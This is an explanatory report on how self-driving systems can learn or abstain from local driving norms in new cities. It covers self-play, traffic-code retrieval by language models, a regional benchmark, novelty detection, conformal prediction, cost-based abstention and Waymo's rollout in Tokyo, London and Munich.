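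Suppose a car learned from drivers who waited for 4-second gaps, and is then trained for a city where drivers enter 3-second gaps. If it can wait for a long gap and still reach its goal in time, waiting barely lowers its reward, and the penalty keeps it waiting for 4-second gaps. If waiting would make it late, the reward favors shorter gaps. But the car then settles on whatever gap works among copies of itself, because the training includes no information about the gaps that local drivers accept.

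A stronger penalty raised realism scores in Singapore but lowered success. The higher realism scores are weak evidence that Boston habits suit Singapore, because the alternative was driving shaped only by a crude reward, and people in any two cities probably drive more like each other than like a system trained that way. The researchers list driving culture among the method's limitations, because social conventions are hard to capture from a map.

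Which side of the road to drive on is an exception. Cars in the practice scenes start in Singapore's lanes, facing the direction of traffic, with goals further along. A policy that drifts to the wrong side soon meets oncoming traffic, so it learns to keep left. Wu and colleagues got the same result by penalizing cars for facing against the direction of their lane.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, tested what happens when nothing determines which side of the road to drive on. They trained ten simulated cars together on a grid and repeated the training 20 times. In some runs the cars learned to keep left, and in others to keep right. Each group did well on its own, but a car did worse when it was moved into a group with the other convention.

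The researchers then added a training term that rewarded the car for matching a few observed actions of the group it would join. Two observations of each of the ten cars were enough for it to learn which side to drive on, though far too few to clone a policy from. A real informal practice has more than two possible versions, so learning one would probably take more observations.

Some conventions are also hard to find through self-play. In another of their experiments, two players could each collect plants worth 1 point or catch a stag together for 5 points each. Agents trained only by self-play never learned to hunt together, but they often did when training included observations of a player who hunted. Slowing down for merging cars could be a similar convention, since it delays each driver a little and benefits them only if others do it too. A policy could practice through self-play on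 a perfect map and never discover it.

NOMAD tested for clashing conventions by mixing cars from five separate training runs. Success rates were almost the same as when all the cars came from one run, which NOMAD attributes to the shared home policy and the penalty. This suggests that a fleet of such cars would drive well together, but it doesn't show that they would fit in with Singapore drivers, since the driving habits in all five runs came from Boston.

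#### How realistic the practice traffic was

Cars in the practice scenes rarely had to deal with each other. In the typical practice scene, the average distance from a car to its nearest neighbor was 124 meters, compared with 27 meters in the test recordings. Even two cars driving straight at each other from that distance, at the typical starting speed of 4.7 meters per second, would take 13 seconds to meet, and the scene ends after 9. Denser practice scenes would be an easy improvement and would better test what self-play can learn about giving way.

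The method also used some local driving data. The map had no posted speed limits, so the researchers used the highest starting speed recorded on each piece of map. If people in a district speed, the practice cars there start fast too. A developer using posted limits would lose that information about how fast local people drive. The traffic density also came from recorded vehicle counts, but moderate errors in it made almost no difference to the results.

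Maps also leave things out. These maps didn't mark curbside parking, and one adapted car that came to a row of parked vehicles was too cautious to reach its goal in time. Another, which started in an unmapped parking area, drove erratically. The reward also has no term for red lights or right of way, so a car could ignore both without penalty as long as it didn't hit anyone or leave the road.

### Looking up the local traffic code

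Written law covers some of what the map and reward leave out. *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents LLaDA, a system that uses GPT-4 to revise a driving plan to fit the local traffic code. LLaDA requires no training and takes only text as input: the plan, the local driver's handbook, a description of the scene, and a description of anything unexpected.

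Suppose a driver from California plans to turn right at a red light in New York City, and someone honks. In Li and colleagues' system, GPT-4 picks one or two keywords from the plan and the situation. The system finds the paragraphs in the local driving handbook that contain those keywords, and GPT-4 uses them to change the plan to waiting for the green light. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave inaccurate instructions without the handbook.

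They tested the system in three ways. In the first, 24 people rated its instructions in eight situations, with the relevant law in front of them. Reportedly, 70.3% found that the instructions strictly followed the law, and 82.8% found them very or extremely helpful. Those percentages match 135 and 159 of the 192 individual ratings. About 30% of the ratings therefore did not judge the instructions to follow the law strictly, which might be acceptable for advice to a tourist but is poor for a car that will act on the instructions.

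In the second test, the researchers checked 50 examples each of a stop sign, a red light, heavy rain and a pedestrian crossing the street, and found no dangerous instructions. With 50 examples of each, the true rate in any one situation could still be as high as 6%. These situations also call for much the same response everywhere, so the test provides little evidence about adapting to local rules.

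The third test used an actual planner, which Li and colleagues had trained on Singapore data and moved to Boston. With LLaDA's guidance, its average distance from the human driver's path over 3 seconds fell from 0.63 meters to 0.62, and its collision rate fell from 0.58% to 0.56%. Differences this small could easily be chance. Few 3-second stretches of driving depend on a rule that differs between the two cities, so an average over all of them would hide any real benefit. Testing only scenes where the law differs would be more informative.

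#### Knowing when to look

Li and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 was too slow to run continuously in a moving car and that the results depend on the quality of the scene description. Newer language models have probably reduced both problems.

A third limitation, which is harder to fix, is that LLaDA corrects a plan only when a human asks it to. The researchers leave an automatic detector of unexpected situations to future work, but norms often change without any sign that something is unusual. A car from Albany that turns right on red in Brooklyn may already be turning by the time someone honks. LLaDA did give the correct answer about turning on red in New York City when nothing unexpected had happened, so a car could check every plan against the traffic code, but it would need a system fast enough to do that.

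*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a legal provision applies only under certain conditions, which a system must identify before it can work out what the car has to do. In Britain, for example, drivers may not enter a yellow box junction unless their exit is clear, but a driver turning right may wait in the box if only oncoming traffic or other right-turning vehicles are in the way. A system can find this rule with a keyword search for "box junction", but it still has to determine which case the car is in.

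Developers can instead build traffic law into training. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) turns provisions of the British Highway Code into logical rules, predicts the consequences of each possible action, and rewards actions that comply. A similar reward term could fill the gap in NOMAD's reward. So far the method has only three rule checks, and the researchers have tested it only on previously collected simulator data. Someone would also have to write new rules for each country.

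### Questions from six unnamed countries

GEODRIVE-BENCH, a benchmark by Ma and colleagues, measures how well models connect a street scene with the local rules. It has 5,053 multiple-choice questions about scenes from China, India, Japan, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The questions cover perception (such as what a sign means), prediction, planning, and knowledge of the region's rules. They never name the country, so a model must infer it from license plates, signs and vehicles.

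The researchers started with about 17,000 candidate questions. To check that the answers depended on local rules, they kept each scene fixed and swapped in other countries' rules. This check and some basic filtering left about 5,800 questions. Experts reviewed a tenth of these, and a language model that agreed with the experts 91% of the time reviewed the whole set, so some of the final questions probably have wrong answers.

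The researchers tested seven open models, all small enough to plausibly run in a car. Overall accuracy ranged from 42% to 61%, with large differences between countries. One model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered 97.0% of American perception questions correctly but only 16.4% of Japanese ones. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model was consistently choosing a particular wrong answer. Japan's stop sign, for instance, is an inverted triangle, which means "give way" in many other countries.

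When the researchers supplied the relevant rule, the model's score on Japanese perception rose to 82.4%. It had evidently detected the signs well enough but hadn't matched them to the right rule. Across the seven models, supplying the rule raised overall accuracy by 12 to 19 percentage points. Asking the models to identify the country and recall its rules on their own usually made them less accurate.

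Identifying the country isn't enough, either. When asked about school warning signs, a model called InternVL3 correctly identified Britain, India and China but treated all three as using a yellow diamond.

#### What happens with the wrong rule

Ma and colleagues also gave the models a rule that didn't apply to the scene, taken from a different section of the same country's handbook. In the three untrained models with published figures, accuracy on perception questions was 20 to 26 points lower than with the right rule. Accuracy on questions about regional rules fell by 11 to 21 points, although the researchers write that these questions suffered most.

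These models scored about 57% overall with an irrelevant rule, when the four categories are weighted by their share of the questions. That is 15 to 20 points lower than with the right rule, but only 1 to 4 points lower than with no rule.

A rule on the right topic from the wrong country could do more harm, because it would contradict the correct answer. The researchers didn't test this, although a car could easily make this mistake if it crossed a border without updating its handbook. Choosing the handbook by the car's map position avoids much of this risk. *DriveCombo* (2026), another benchmark of traffic rules, names the jurisdiction in every question, which is closer to how a developer would use such a model.

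InternVL3-8B did about as well with the whole handbook as with only the relevant rule, but Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 83% to 51% on planning questions. A search step like LLaDA's is worth having for models like Qwen3-VL-8B.

#### Training the rules into the model

Ma and colleagues also developed DriveOPD, a training method that removes the need for a handbook when the model is in use. They make two copies of a model, a "teacher" and a "student". The teacher gets the picture, the question and the country's handbook, with the country's name removed. The student gets only the picture and the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each next word closer to the teacher's, so it learns to answer as if it had the handbook.

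After this training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overall accuracy without a handbook rose from 57.9% to 75.7%, and its score on Japanese perception from 16.4% to 97.2%. Differences between countries also shrank by more than half. The trained models were less easily misled, as the figures for InternVL3-8B show:

| Questions | Untrained, right rule | Untrained, wrong rule | Trained, right rule | Trained, wrong rule |
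|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 88.3% | 62.7% | 85.1% | 83.2% |
| Prediction | 75.8% | 59.8% | 75.5% | 72.2% |
| Planning | 81.2% | 65.2% | 85.4% | 81.2% |
| Regional rules | 61.2% | 39.8% | 67.1% | 62.9% |

However, the trained models had an advantage because they were tested on the same 5,053 questions used to train them. The researchers argue that this doesn't leak the answers, since the training never used the answer key. But the student model had already trained on each question with a teacher model that was given the rules, so the scores don't show how well the student would do on a new street in Japan. Holding back a fifth of the questions from training and testing on those would have measured this.

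Storing rules in a model also makes them harder to update. If a country changes its law, a developer who supplies the handbook as text can edit a paragraph, while one who used DriveOPD has to retrain the model.

#### Answering questions is not driving

A model that chooses "yield to the pedestrian" from a list may still be unable to brake smoothly or judge when the pedestrian has decided to wait. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't directly measure how a model would plan its movements.

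The scores also depend only partly on the pictures. InternVL3-8B got 61.0% of questions right with the pictures and 48.5% without them. The researchers suggest that models can often answer prediction and planning questions correctly by picking the cautious option. A car that always did this on a real road might never get through a busy junction.

### What each source can supply

For the four kinds of norm that a recorded action mixes together, the sources in this section offer the following:

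| Kind of norm | Map, with self-play | Traffic code | Home policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written law | Lane directions, and speed limits if marked | Most of it | Home law, which may not apply |
| Coordination conventions | Those drawn on the map, such as the side of the road | Those written into law | Home conventions, which may be dangerous |
| Informal practice | Only what road layout and traffic force on every driver | Descriptions, rarely quantities | Home practice |
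| Moral priorities | None | Prohibitions, where they exist | Very little |

A traffic code is useful only if it covers the place where the car is driving. Ma and colleagues' handbook gives the general American rule on turning right on red, but a car in New York City has to follow the city's own rule.

Written sources can describe informal practice, but not precisely enough to program a car. The same handbook's entry on pedestrian crossings in India notes that the law requires drivers to yield, but that in practice they slow down and assert themselves. A planner can't turn that description into a speed or a distance. The law also forbids this practice, so a developer would have to decide whether a car should follow it before trying to teach it.

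Moral priorities enter these systems mainly through the numbers engineers choose. Under NOMAD's reward, a car that touched another for a single time step and still reached its goal would earn 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, while one that arrived late without touching anyone would earn 0. The researchers deliberately chose simple weights for a simulator and used the same ones for every city. Where the law addresses such priorities, as it does in Germany, a developer can build the legal requirement in as a fixed limit.

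A developer with a good map and the right traffic code therefore still doesn't know the informal local driving norms. Learning them requires watching people, but may not require enough recordings to train a driving model. A hundred observations spread over ten junctions would be a reasonable start for estimating how often local drivers accept a 3-second gap.

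## Deciding when to abstain

Until someone has made those observations, a car in a new city has no reliable local norm to follow. It can follow the home norm anyway, or it can abstain, which means not acting on the learned norm. There are four ways to abstain:

- *Not entering.* The operator keeps the car out of a city, a district or a type of road.
- *Handing over.* A person takes the controls.
- *Asking.* The system stays in control but gets an answer from a person before it acts.
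- *Using a fixed cautious rule.* The system falls back on something simple, such as always giving way.

An operator can decide months in advance to keep a car out of a place. Handing over control or asking for advice works only if the system notices a problem while a person still has time to respond, and if that person knows the local norm. Someone in Phoenix advising a car in Tokyo may just repeat the Phoenix norm the car already learned. A fixed rule doesn't need anyone on call, but a rule that is cautious at home may be dangerous elsewhere.

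The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes several automatic fallbacks. One program predicts which states a vehicle could reach in the next few moments and passes control to a simpler safety controller if any of them is unsafe. Another, FORTRESS, uses a large general-purpose model to propose fallbacks as they are needed, and accepts a fallback if it isn't close to a known failure. A fallback that offends or confuses local drivers would pass that check unless somebody had already listed it as a failure.

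### Stopping is also an action

Stopping when uncertain can create risks and delays. Wolmar (2026), in *London is the big test for driverless cars*, describes overtaking a test car that had stopped in the middle of a single-lane, one-way street because it could not determine whether a car that someone was parking was in its way. Wolmar is a longtime skeptic of driverless cars, and this is one anecdote. But the London Assembly Transport Committee also heard that hesitant vehicles and unexpected maneuvers were causing risk, and its report, *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), raises concerns about delays to buses.

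Stopping also delays people outside the car. A one-minute stop delays a lone passenger by one minute, but if a bus carrying 60 people is stuck behind, the total delay is 61 person-minutes. An operator that counts only its own passenger's time will stop too often.

Other road users also interpret a stop. On a narrow street, oncoming drivers may take a stationary car as an offer to let them through. A pedestrian may take it as an invitation to cross, and step into a second lane where nobody has stopped. Two cars that both always give way will sit facing each other. If local people learn that a certain kind of car always yields, some will start walking out in front of it, so the fixed rule can change the behavior it was meant to accommodate.

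*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests a related problem by giving a car faulty high-level commands in a highway simulator. Conventional safety monitors, which check whether the vehicle is safe, didn't catch commands that made the trip impossible to complete. For example, a car could wait so long for a perfect gap to change lanes that it misses its exit. The paper's monitor predicts where each command would lead and rejects those that leave no way to finish the trip. The car completed more trips with this monitor, but only when early detection was combined with a good fallback.

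### Why detectors can miss a change of norm

Unless a person is watching all the time, something has to trigger the handover or the question. Many systems use a *novelty detector*, which scores how much an observation differs from the training data. Others run several models and measure how much their outputs differ.

Both can reveal input shift. But under pure norm shift, $p(s)$ stays the same and only $p(a \mid s)$ changes, so a detector that uses only $s$ will produce the same scores in both populations.

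*A Shared Encoder Is Not a Shared Task* (2026) points out that a model's predictions are a function of its inputs, so they can't contain information that the inputs lack. More computation therefore can't supply the missing information, but another sensor, a human judgment, or an outcome that becomes known later can.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) demonstrates the problem on ten ordinary tabular datasets. The researchers changed the correct answers and left the inputs alone. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a shifted case higher than an unshifted one, so 0.5 is chance level. On nine datasets, accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, while AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. On the tenth, AUROC reached 0.79, but only because the sampling procedure had also slightly altered the inputs.

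Real moves usually change both the norms and the scenery. A car that goes from Albany to Berlin will see unfamiliar signs and license plates, and a novelty detector will probably react to them, but its alarm doesn't distinguish a new norm from new scenery. In an image experiment in *A Shared Encoder Is Not a Shared Task*, standard detectors reliably separated new kinds of object from clean, familiar images (AUROC 0.94 to 1.00). When the familiar images had altered colors and lighting, the same detectors hardly separated them from new objects (0.50 to 0.57). A car with such a detector might call for help because of a sunset in Berlin, yet turn illegally on red in Brooklyn without any alarm.

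*Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) notes, however, that detectors without labels can find more than input shift if the developer is willing to make assumptions. For example, a developer might assume that scenes in which drivers give way look the same in every city but occur more often in some. A detector can then pick up the difference in the mix of scenes between cities. This assumption fails in the case that matters most here, when two identical-looking scenes call for different actions.

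### Signals that remain

The simplest basis for abstaining is *known location*. The operator keeps a list of places where somebody has checked the norm model against local behavior, and the car abstains everywhere else. This is enough to separate Albany from Brooklyn. Boundaries are harder to draw for informal practices, such as making room for merging cars, because nobody publishes maps of where drivers follow them.

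*Other people's reactions* contain information about $p(a \mid s)$ itself. If the home model predicts that 90% of oncoming drivers will give way and only 30% do, something is wrong, even if the street looks ordinary. A horn, a following driver who overtakes, or a safety driver who grabs the wheel is also evidence, but it's less clear. For example, drivers in some cities honk just to announce themselves. The car sees reactions to its own behavior only after it has acted, so it's safer to begin by watching how local people treat one another.

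A developer who has some local actions to compare can run more precise tests. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) constructs two tasks with the same distribution of inputs but different rules for the answer. Comparing the inputs can't reveal the change in rules because their distributions are the same, but fitting a model to each task and comparing how much each input affects each model's predictions does. For driving, this could show that home drivers respond to the length of a gap while local drivers respond to flashing headlights, provided the recordings include the headlights.

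*Variation among the training places* can show where a learned norm may not transfer, even before the car has observed any local drivers. If drivers in ten training cities all treat a situation alike, drivers in an eleventh probably do too. If the ten are split evenly, the home answer will probably be wrong about half the time. A developer could train one policy per city and have the car abstain where the policies disagree. With AnyD, the model that takes a city label as input, the developer could instead try every label on the same image and compare the predicted paths. Some of the disagreement would come from differences in cameras rather than norms.

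### A driving method that uses disagreement

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas et al., 2020) presents an early driving system that acts on disagreement among models. The system uses several imitation models, each trained on a different random resample of the same demonstrations. Each model $k$ gives a plan $y$ a score, $\log q_k(y \mid x)$, which is higher when a demonstrator is more likely, under that model, to drive that way in scene $x$. The variance of the plan's scores across models measures how unfamiliar the scene is.

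The system then plans cautiously. Suppose three models score a fast turn at −1, −1 and −12, and all three score a slow turn at −4. A car using only the first model would choose the fast turn. The worst-case version of the method ranks each plan by its lowest score, so it chooses the slow turn (−4) over the fast one (−12). Another version ranks plans by their average score and would also choose the slow turn here, because the fast turn averages about −4.7.

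Filos and colleagues trained these systems in one simulated town and tested them on types of road that the town didn't have. A trip counted as a success if the car reached its destination without breaking a rule or crashing.

| New situation | Single model | Average of models | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns at unusual angles | 74.3% | 84.3% | 87.1% |
| Hills | 70.0% | 97.5% | 87.5% |
| Roundabouts | 20.0% | 38.0% | 42.0% |

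Caution helped in all three, but the cars still failed on most roundabout trips. Filos and colleagues also recorded the models' disagreement four seconds before crashes and found it a useful warning. They added a version that asks an expert driver to take over when the disagreement exceeds a threshold, and learns from the expert's driving. It succeeded more often with more demonstrations, but it learned inefficiently and could forget earlier skills.

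All of this evidence concerns input shift. The simulator's rule-based autopilot provided the demonstrations and also stood in for the expert in the new places, so the norm never changed. The method would probably help much less under norm shift. Its models all learn from the same demonstrators, so if those demonstrators drive on and expect others to give way, every model will give that plan a similarly high score, and taking the worst score will offer no protection.

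Newer monitors use a planner's internal representation of the scene. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that the novelty of the camera image, or of a bird's-eye view built from it, barely predicted planning failures. A monitor trained with labeled failures did much better. Some of these tests are easier than they sound, however. Whether the car had a command to turn was enough to predict, with an AUROC of 0.795, whether the planned heading would differ from the human driver's by more than 10 degrees. A monitor trained on failures in one population also learns what counts as a failure there, so it needs new labels to detect a different norm.

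### A robot that asks for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask a person what to do. A language model proposes four next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence.

These confidences may be badly inflated, so the researchers calibrate them with a method called *conformal prediction*. They collect a few hundred scenarios with known correct answers and measure the model's confidence in the correct option. Suppose that confidence is at least 0.2 in 85% of the scenarios. In a new scenario, the robot then keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.2. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks for help.

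In one example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in a microwave, and the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the robot's confidence is 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one, both stay in the set and the robot asks which to use. With confidences of 0.85 and 0.10, it would go ahead with the plastic bowl.

The correct option is in the set about 85% of the time, however poor the language model is. The researchers calibrate slightly more strictly, so that the target holds for 99% of the calibration samples they might have drawn. With a poorer model, the robot asks for help more often. In kitchen tasks with an 85% target, a robot using PaLM 2 chose correctly 87% of the time and asked for help 67% of the time. Without help, it chose correctly only 62% of the time. A robot using GPT-3.5 also met the target, but asked for help 86% of the time.

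The guarantee covers the choice of a step but not its execution, and the kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks. Asking for help also demands people's attention. In a separate task, a robot sorting toy food with a 75% target needed help in 92% of trials. A person in a kitchen can tolerate that, but a passenger at a busy junction can't answer a question every time another car approaches.

### Why a guarantee from home may not hold

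KnowNo's guarantee covers new scenarios from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios, so it does not extend to a system moved to a different population. In the food-sorting task, a simulated person liked eggs and fruit and disliked donuts, and the robot was told only some of these preferences. In the home of someone who preferred donuts, the robot could see the same food and hear the same instruction, but the right answers would differ.

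Suppose the set contains the correct option 90% of the time in the source population. In the target population, the correct option changes in 30% of scenarios to one that the model gives a low probability and leaves out of the set. If coverage stays at 90% in the other scenarios, overall coverage falls to 0.7 × 90% = 63%. Because the inputs haven't changed, the robot asks the operator for help exactly as often as before.

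Researchers have proposed several repairs, which differ in what they assume:

- *Reweighting.* The developer gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new place. As *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) explains, this assumes that the relationship between input and answer stays the same, so it repairs only input shift.
- *Allowing for a limited shift.* *When Environments Shift* (2026) plans with a wider safety margin that holds for any shift up to a chosen size. The developer still has to know how far the target differs from home, which is difficult without local data.
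- *Using several training places.* *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) considers calibration data from a mixture of domains. If coverage is 95% in an easy city and 75% in a hard one, an equal mixture gives 85%, but a target resembling the hard city gets only 75%. Weighting the domains to match the target can correct this, if the target resembles a mixture of places already in the data.
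- *Recalibrating locally.* *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) finds that guarantees fail when, for example, a disease is more common in the new population, and recommends a new calibration set.

Recalibration is the only one of these options that deals directly with an unfamiliar norm, and the labeling can be quick. Ren and colleagues, who used 400 examples in their experiments, report that labeling a single-step calibration set takes about an hour and a half. Collecting representative scenes would take longer, and the labelers have to know the local norm.

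Newer systems still have this problem. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses conformal prediction to set an alarm threshold for two-armed robots. It warns that the method's guarantee doesn't strictly hold once the environment or the operators' behavior changes. The guarantee also limits only false alarms, not missed failures, even in the original setting.

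A system can also invalidate its own guarantee by adapting. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that updating agents' safety margins changes how the agents act, and therefore the data they encounter. If a fleet starts entering shorter gaps, other drivers may brake earlier or block it. The developer would then need to recalibrate with the new policy on the road.

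### When waiting costs less than acting

Abstaining is right when it costs less than the best available action is expected to cost:

$$c_{\text{abstain}} < \min_a \sum_n P(n)\, C(a,n)$$

Here $n$ is a norm that might be in force, $P(n)$ is the probability that it is, and $C(a,n)$ is the cost of action $a$ if it is.

Suppose a car reaches a street with room for only one vehicle at a time. Under the home norm, 90% of oncoming drivers give way, so the car should drive on. Under an alternative norm, only 30% do, so it should enter and pull into the first space to let them past. Acting on the wrong norm incurs a loss of 10, because the cars collide or block the street. Waiting in a side road until the street is empty incurs a loss of 2.

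If the home norm has a probability of 0.7, driving on has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3, and pulling in has an expected loss of 0.7 × 10 = 7. Waiting has a lower expected loss than either, so the car should wait, even though the home norm is probably right.

While it waits, it watches two oncoming drivers refuse to give way to other cars. If the refusals are independent, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{home} \mid \text{two refusals}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.1^2}{0.7 \times 0.1^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2} = \frac{0.007}{0.154} \approx 0.045$$

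Acting on the rival norm now costs about 0.45 in expectation, so the car should stop waiting and pull in as local drivers do. Other observations lead to different decisions:

| What the car has seen | Probability of home norm | Expected cost of best action | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 3.0 | Wait |
| One driver gives way | 87.5% | 1.25 | Follow home norm |
| One refuses | 25% | 2.5 | Wait |
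| One gives way, one refuses | 50% | 5.0 | Wait |
| Two refuse | 4.5% | 0.45 | Follow rival norm |

#### Changing the costs

With these costs, the car should wait whenever the probability of the home norm is between 20% and 80%. If a bus is stuck behind it and waiting costs 4, that range shrinks to between 40% and 60%, so the car should follow the home norm at the start. If a mistake costs 100, two refusals are no longer enough to justify following the rival norm, because the expected cost of doing so would still be about 4.5, more than that of waiting. After a third refusal, it would be about 0.7.

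The two mistakes are rarely equally harmful. Suppose we assign a loss of 50 to driving on wrongly, because it can cause a head-on collision, and 2.5 to pulling in wrongly, because it only causes a short standoff. At the start, the expected loss is 15 for driving on and 1.75 for pulling in, so the car should pull in at once. A fixed cautious rule is best in situations like this, where one of the actions does little harm even when it's wrong.

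Waiting may also only postpone the decision. Suppose the car incurs a loss of 2 by watching one oncoming driver and must then act. There is a 72% chance that the driver gives way, after which the loss from acting is 1.25, and a 28% chance that the driver refuses, after which it is 2.5. The average loss from acting is then 1.6, so the total loss from waiting is 3.6, compared with 3 for acting immediately. Watching is therefore not worthwhile for one car on one trip. But if ten cars share what the first one learns, their total loss is 2 + 10 × 1.6 = 18, compared with 30 if they all act without watching. This favors having a fleet watch a new city before it relies on any norm there.

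#### When refusals are not independent

The second refusal is much weaker evidence if the second driver was only copying the first. If the second driver always copies the first, the probability of the home norm stays at 25% after both refusals, and the car should keep waiting. If the second driver copies half the time and otherwise decides independently, the probability is about 18%. Following the rival norm then has an expected loss of about 1.8, which is barely better than waiting.

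The car's hesitation can also affect the evidence. Suppose the drivers who refuse can see that the car is hesitating, and half of drivers under the home norm don't give way to a hesitating car. If drivers under the rival norm still refuse 70% of the time, the home norm has a probability of 54% after two refusals. The best action then has an expected loss of about 4.6. A car that treated these refusals like those in the table would wrongly conclude that it had found a new norm, when it had mostly observed the effect of its own waiting.

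A developer can estimate the initial probability from the training cities. If drivers follow the home norm in seven of ten, 0.7 is a rough but sensible starting point. A developer with data from only one city can't make this estimate, and should check whether the decision would change at 0.5 or 0.9. In this example, the car should wait at 0.5 and follow the home norm at 0.9, where following it has an expected loss of 1.

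### Waymo in Tokyo, London and Munich

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, uses several forms of abstention when it enters a new country. It stays within a limited area, keeps human drivers at the wheel, collects local data, and removes the drivers only with official permission.

#### Tokyo

Before Waymo's cars first drove in Tokyo, The Robot Report described a plan for drivers from Nihon Kotsu, a local taxi company, to drive them manually in seven central wards. Trials there began in April 2025, according to News On Japan's *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027*. The cars now drive themselves, with Nihon Kotsu drivers supervising.

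Waymo's *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027* (September 2026) announces a driverless service for the following year, with a fleet that would grow to around 100 vehicles. The date depends on regulatory approval and on further validation of the technology and the companies' joint operations. Moon's *Waymo and Toyota will soon start testing their robotaxis in Japan* (October 2026) reports that Waymo and Toyota would also begin testing self-driving Toyota bZ4X cars in Japan in 2027.

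#### London

In April, Waymo (2026) described its preparations for London. It had tested its system on a closed course, and local professionals had driven tens of thousands of miles, which its engineers had used to train the system in a simulated London. Waymo was starting autonomous driving with specialists behind the wheel and aimed to open a driverless service within the year. In October, Wolmar wrote that a couple of dozen driverless vehicles were being tested in London, all still with safety drivers.

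Waymo can't decide on its own to remove the driver. The British government issues permits for driverless passenger services, and Transport for London must consent before one can operate in London. By October, Transport for London had not published its guidance on when it would consent. Slashdot's *Waymo Is Expanding to Germany* (2026), which reposts a news story, reports that Waymo has applied for a British license. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that no operator had completed the first stage of the permit process in London as of September 4. Wayve and Uber began carrying paying passengers in London on September 3 under ordinary private-hire rules, which require a licensed driver in the seat who remains legally responsible.

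#### Munich

Munich is at the earliest stage. Waymo's *Servus München* (August 2026) describes manual driving and detailed mapping, followed by tests with specialists at the wheel. The company hopes to open to the public toward the end of 2027 and is still discussing approvals with officials. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Have 16 Times Fewer Serious Crashes* reports that Waymo is seeking a permit for Level 4 driving, in which the car needs no driver under specified conditions. Herger's *First Waymo Spotted in Munich* (2026) shows a Waymo car in a tunnel in September with a safety driver on board.

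#### What supervised driving can reveal

Local safety drivers can catch cases that a novelty detector can't, where a scene looks familiar but calls for a different action. When a Nihon Kotsu driver takes over because the car is waiting for a gap that no Tokyo driver would wait for, the takeover labels the scene with the local action. But safety drivers have more reason to intervene when the car is dangerous than when it is awkward, so Waymo would have to ask them to report the awkward cases too. Its announcements for the three cities don't give the number of takeovers or the standard that the cars must meet before the driver leaves.

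They rely mainly on safety results from elsewhere. The Munich announcement cites 350 million driverless kilometers, with one-sixteenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. The London committee remains unconvinced that American results will carry over to London's complex roads. Its doubt is reasonable because Waymo measured the crash rate among American road users, and that rate, like a conformal guarantee, may not hold after a move. Still, a car that has learned to avoid serious crashes in many American cities has probably learned much that applies in London.

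Supervised tests can't show whether Waymo's driverless cars would have more serious crashes than human drivers in London. In April, Waymo estimated that it was preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days while driving 4 million miles a week, and that its cars had 92% fewer such crashes than human drivers. On those estimates, human drivers in its American cities have one about every 4.2 million miles. If London is similar, Waymo would need about 12.6 million driverless miles there without a serious-injury crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars do no worse. That would take 100 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, more than two years. Tens of thousands of supervised miles are enough, however, to measure how often London drivers give way on narrow streets, and how long Waymo's cars wait when those drivers don't.
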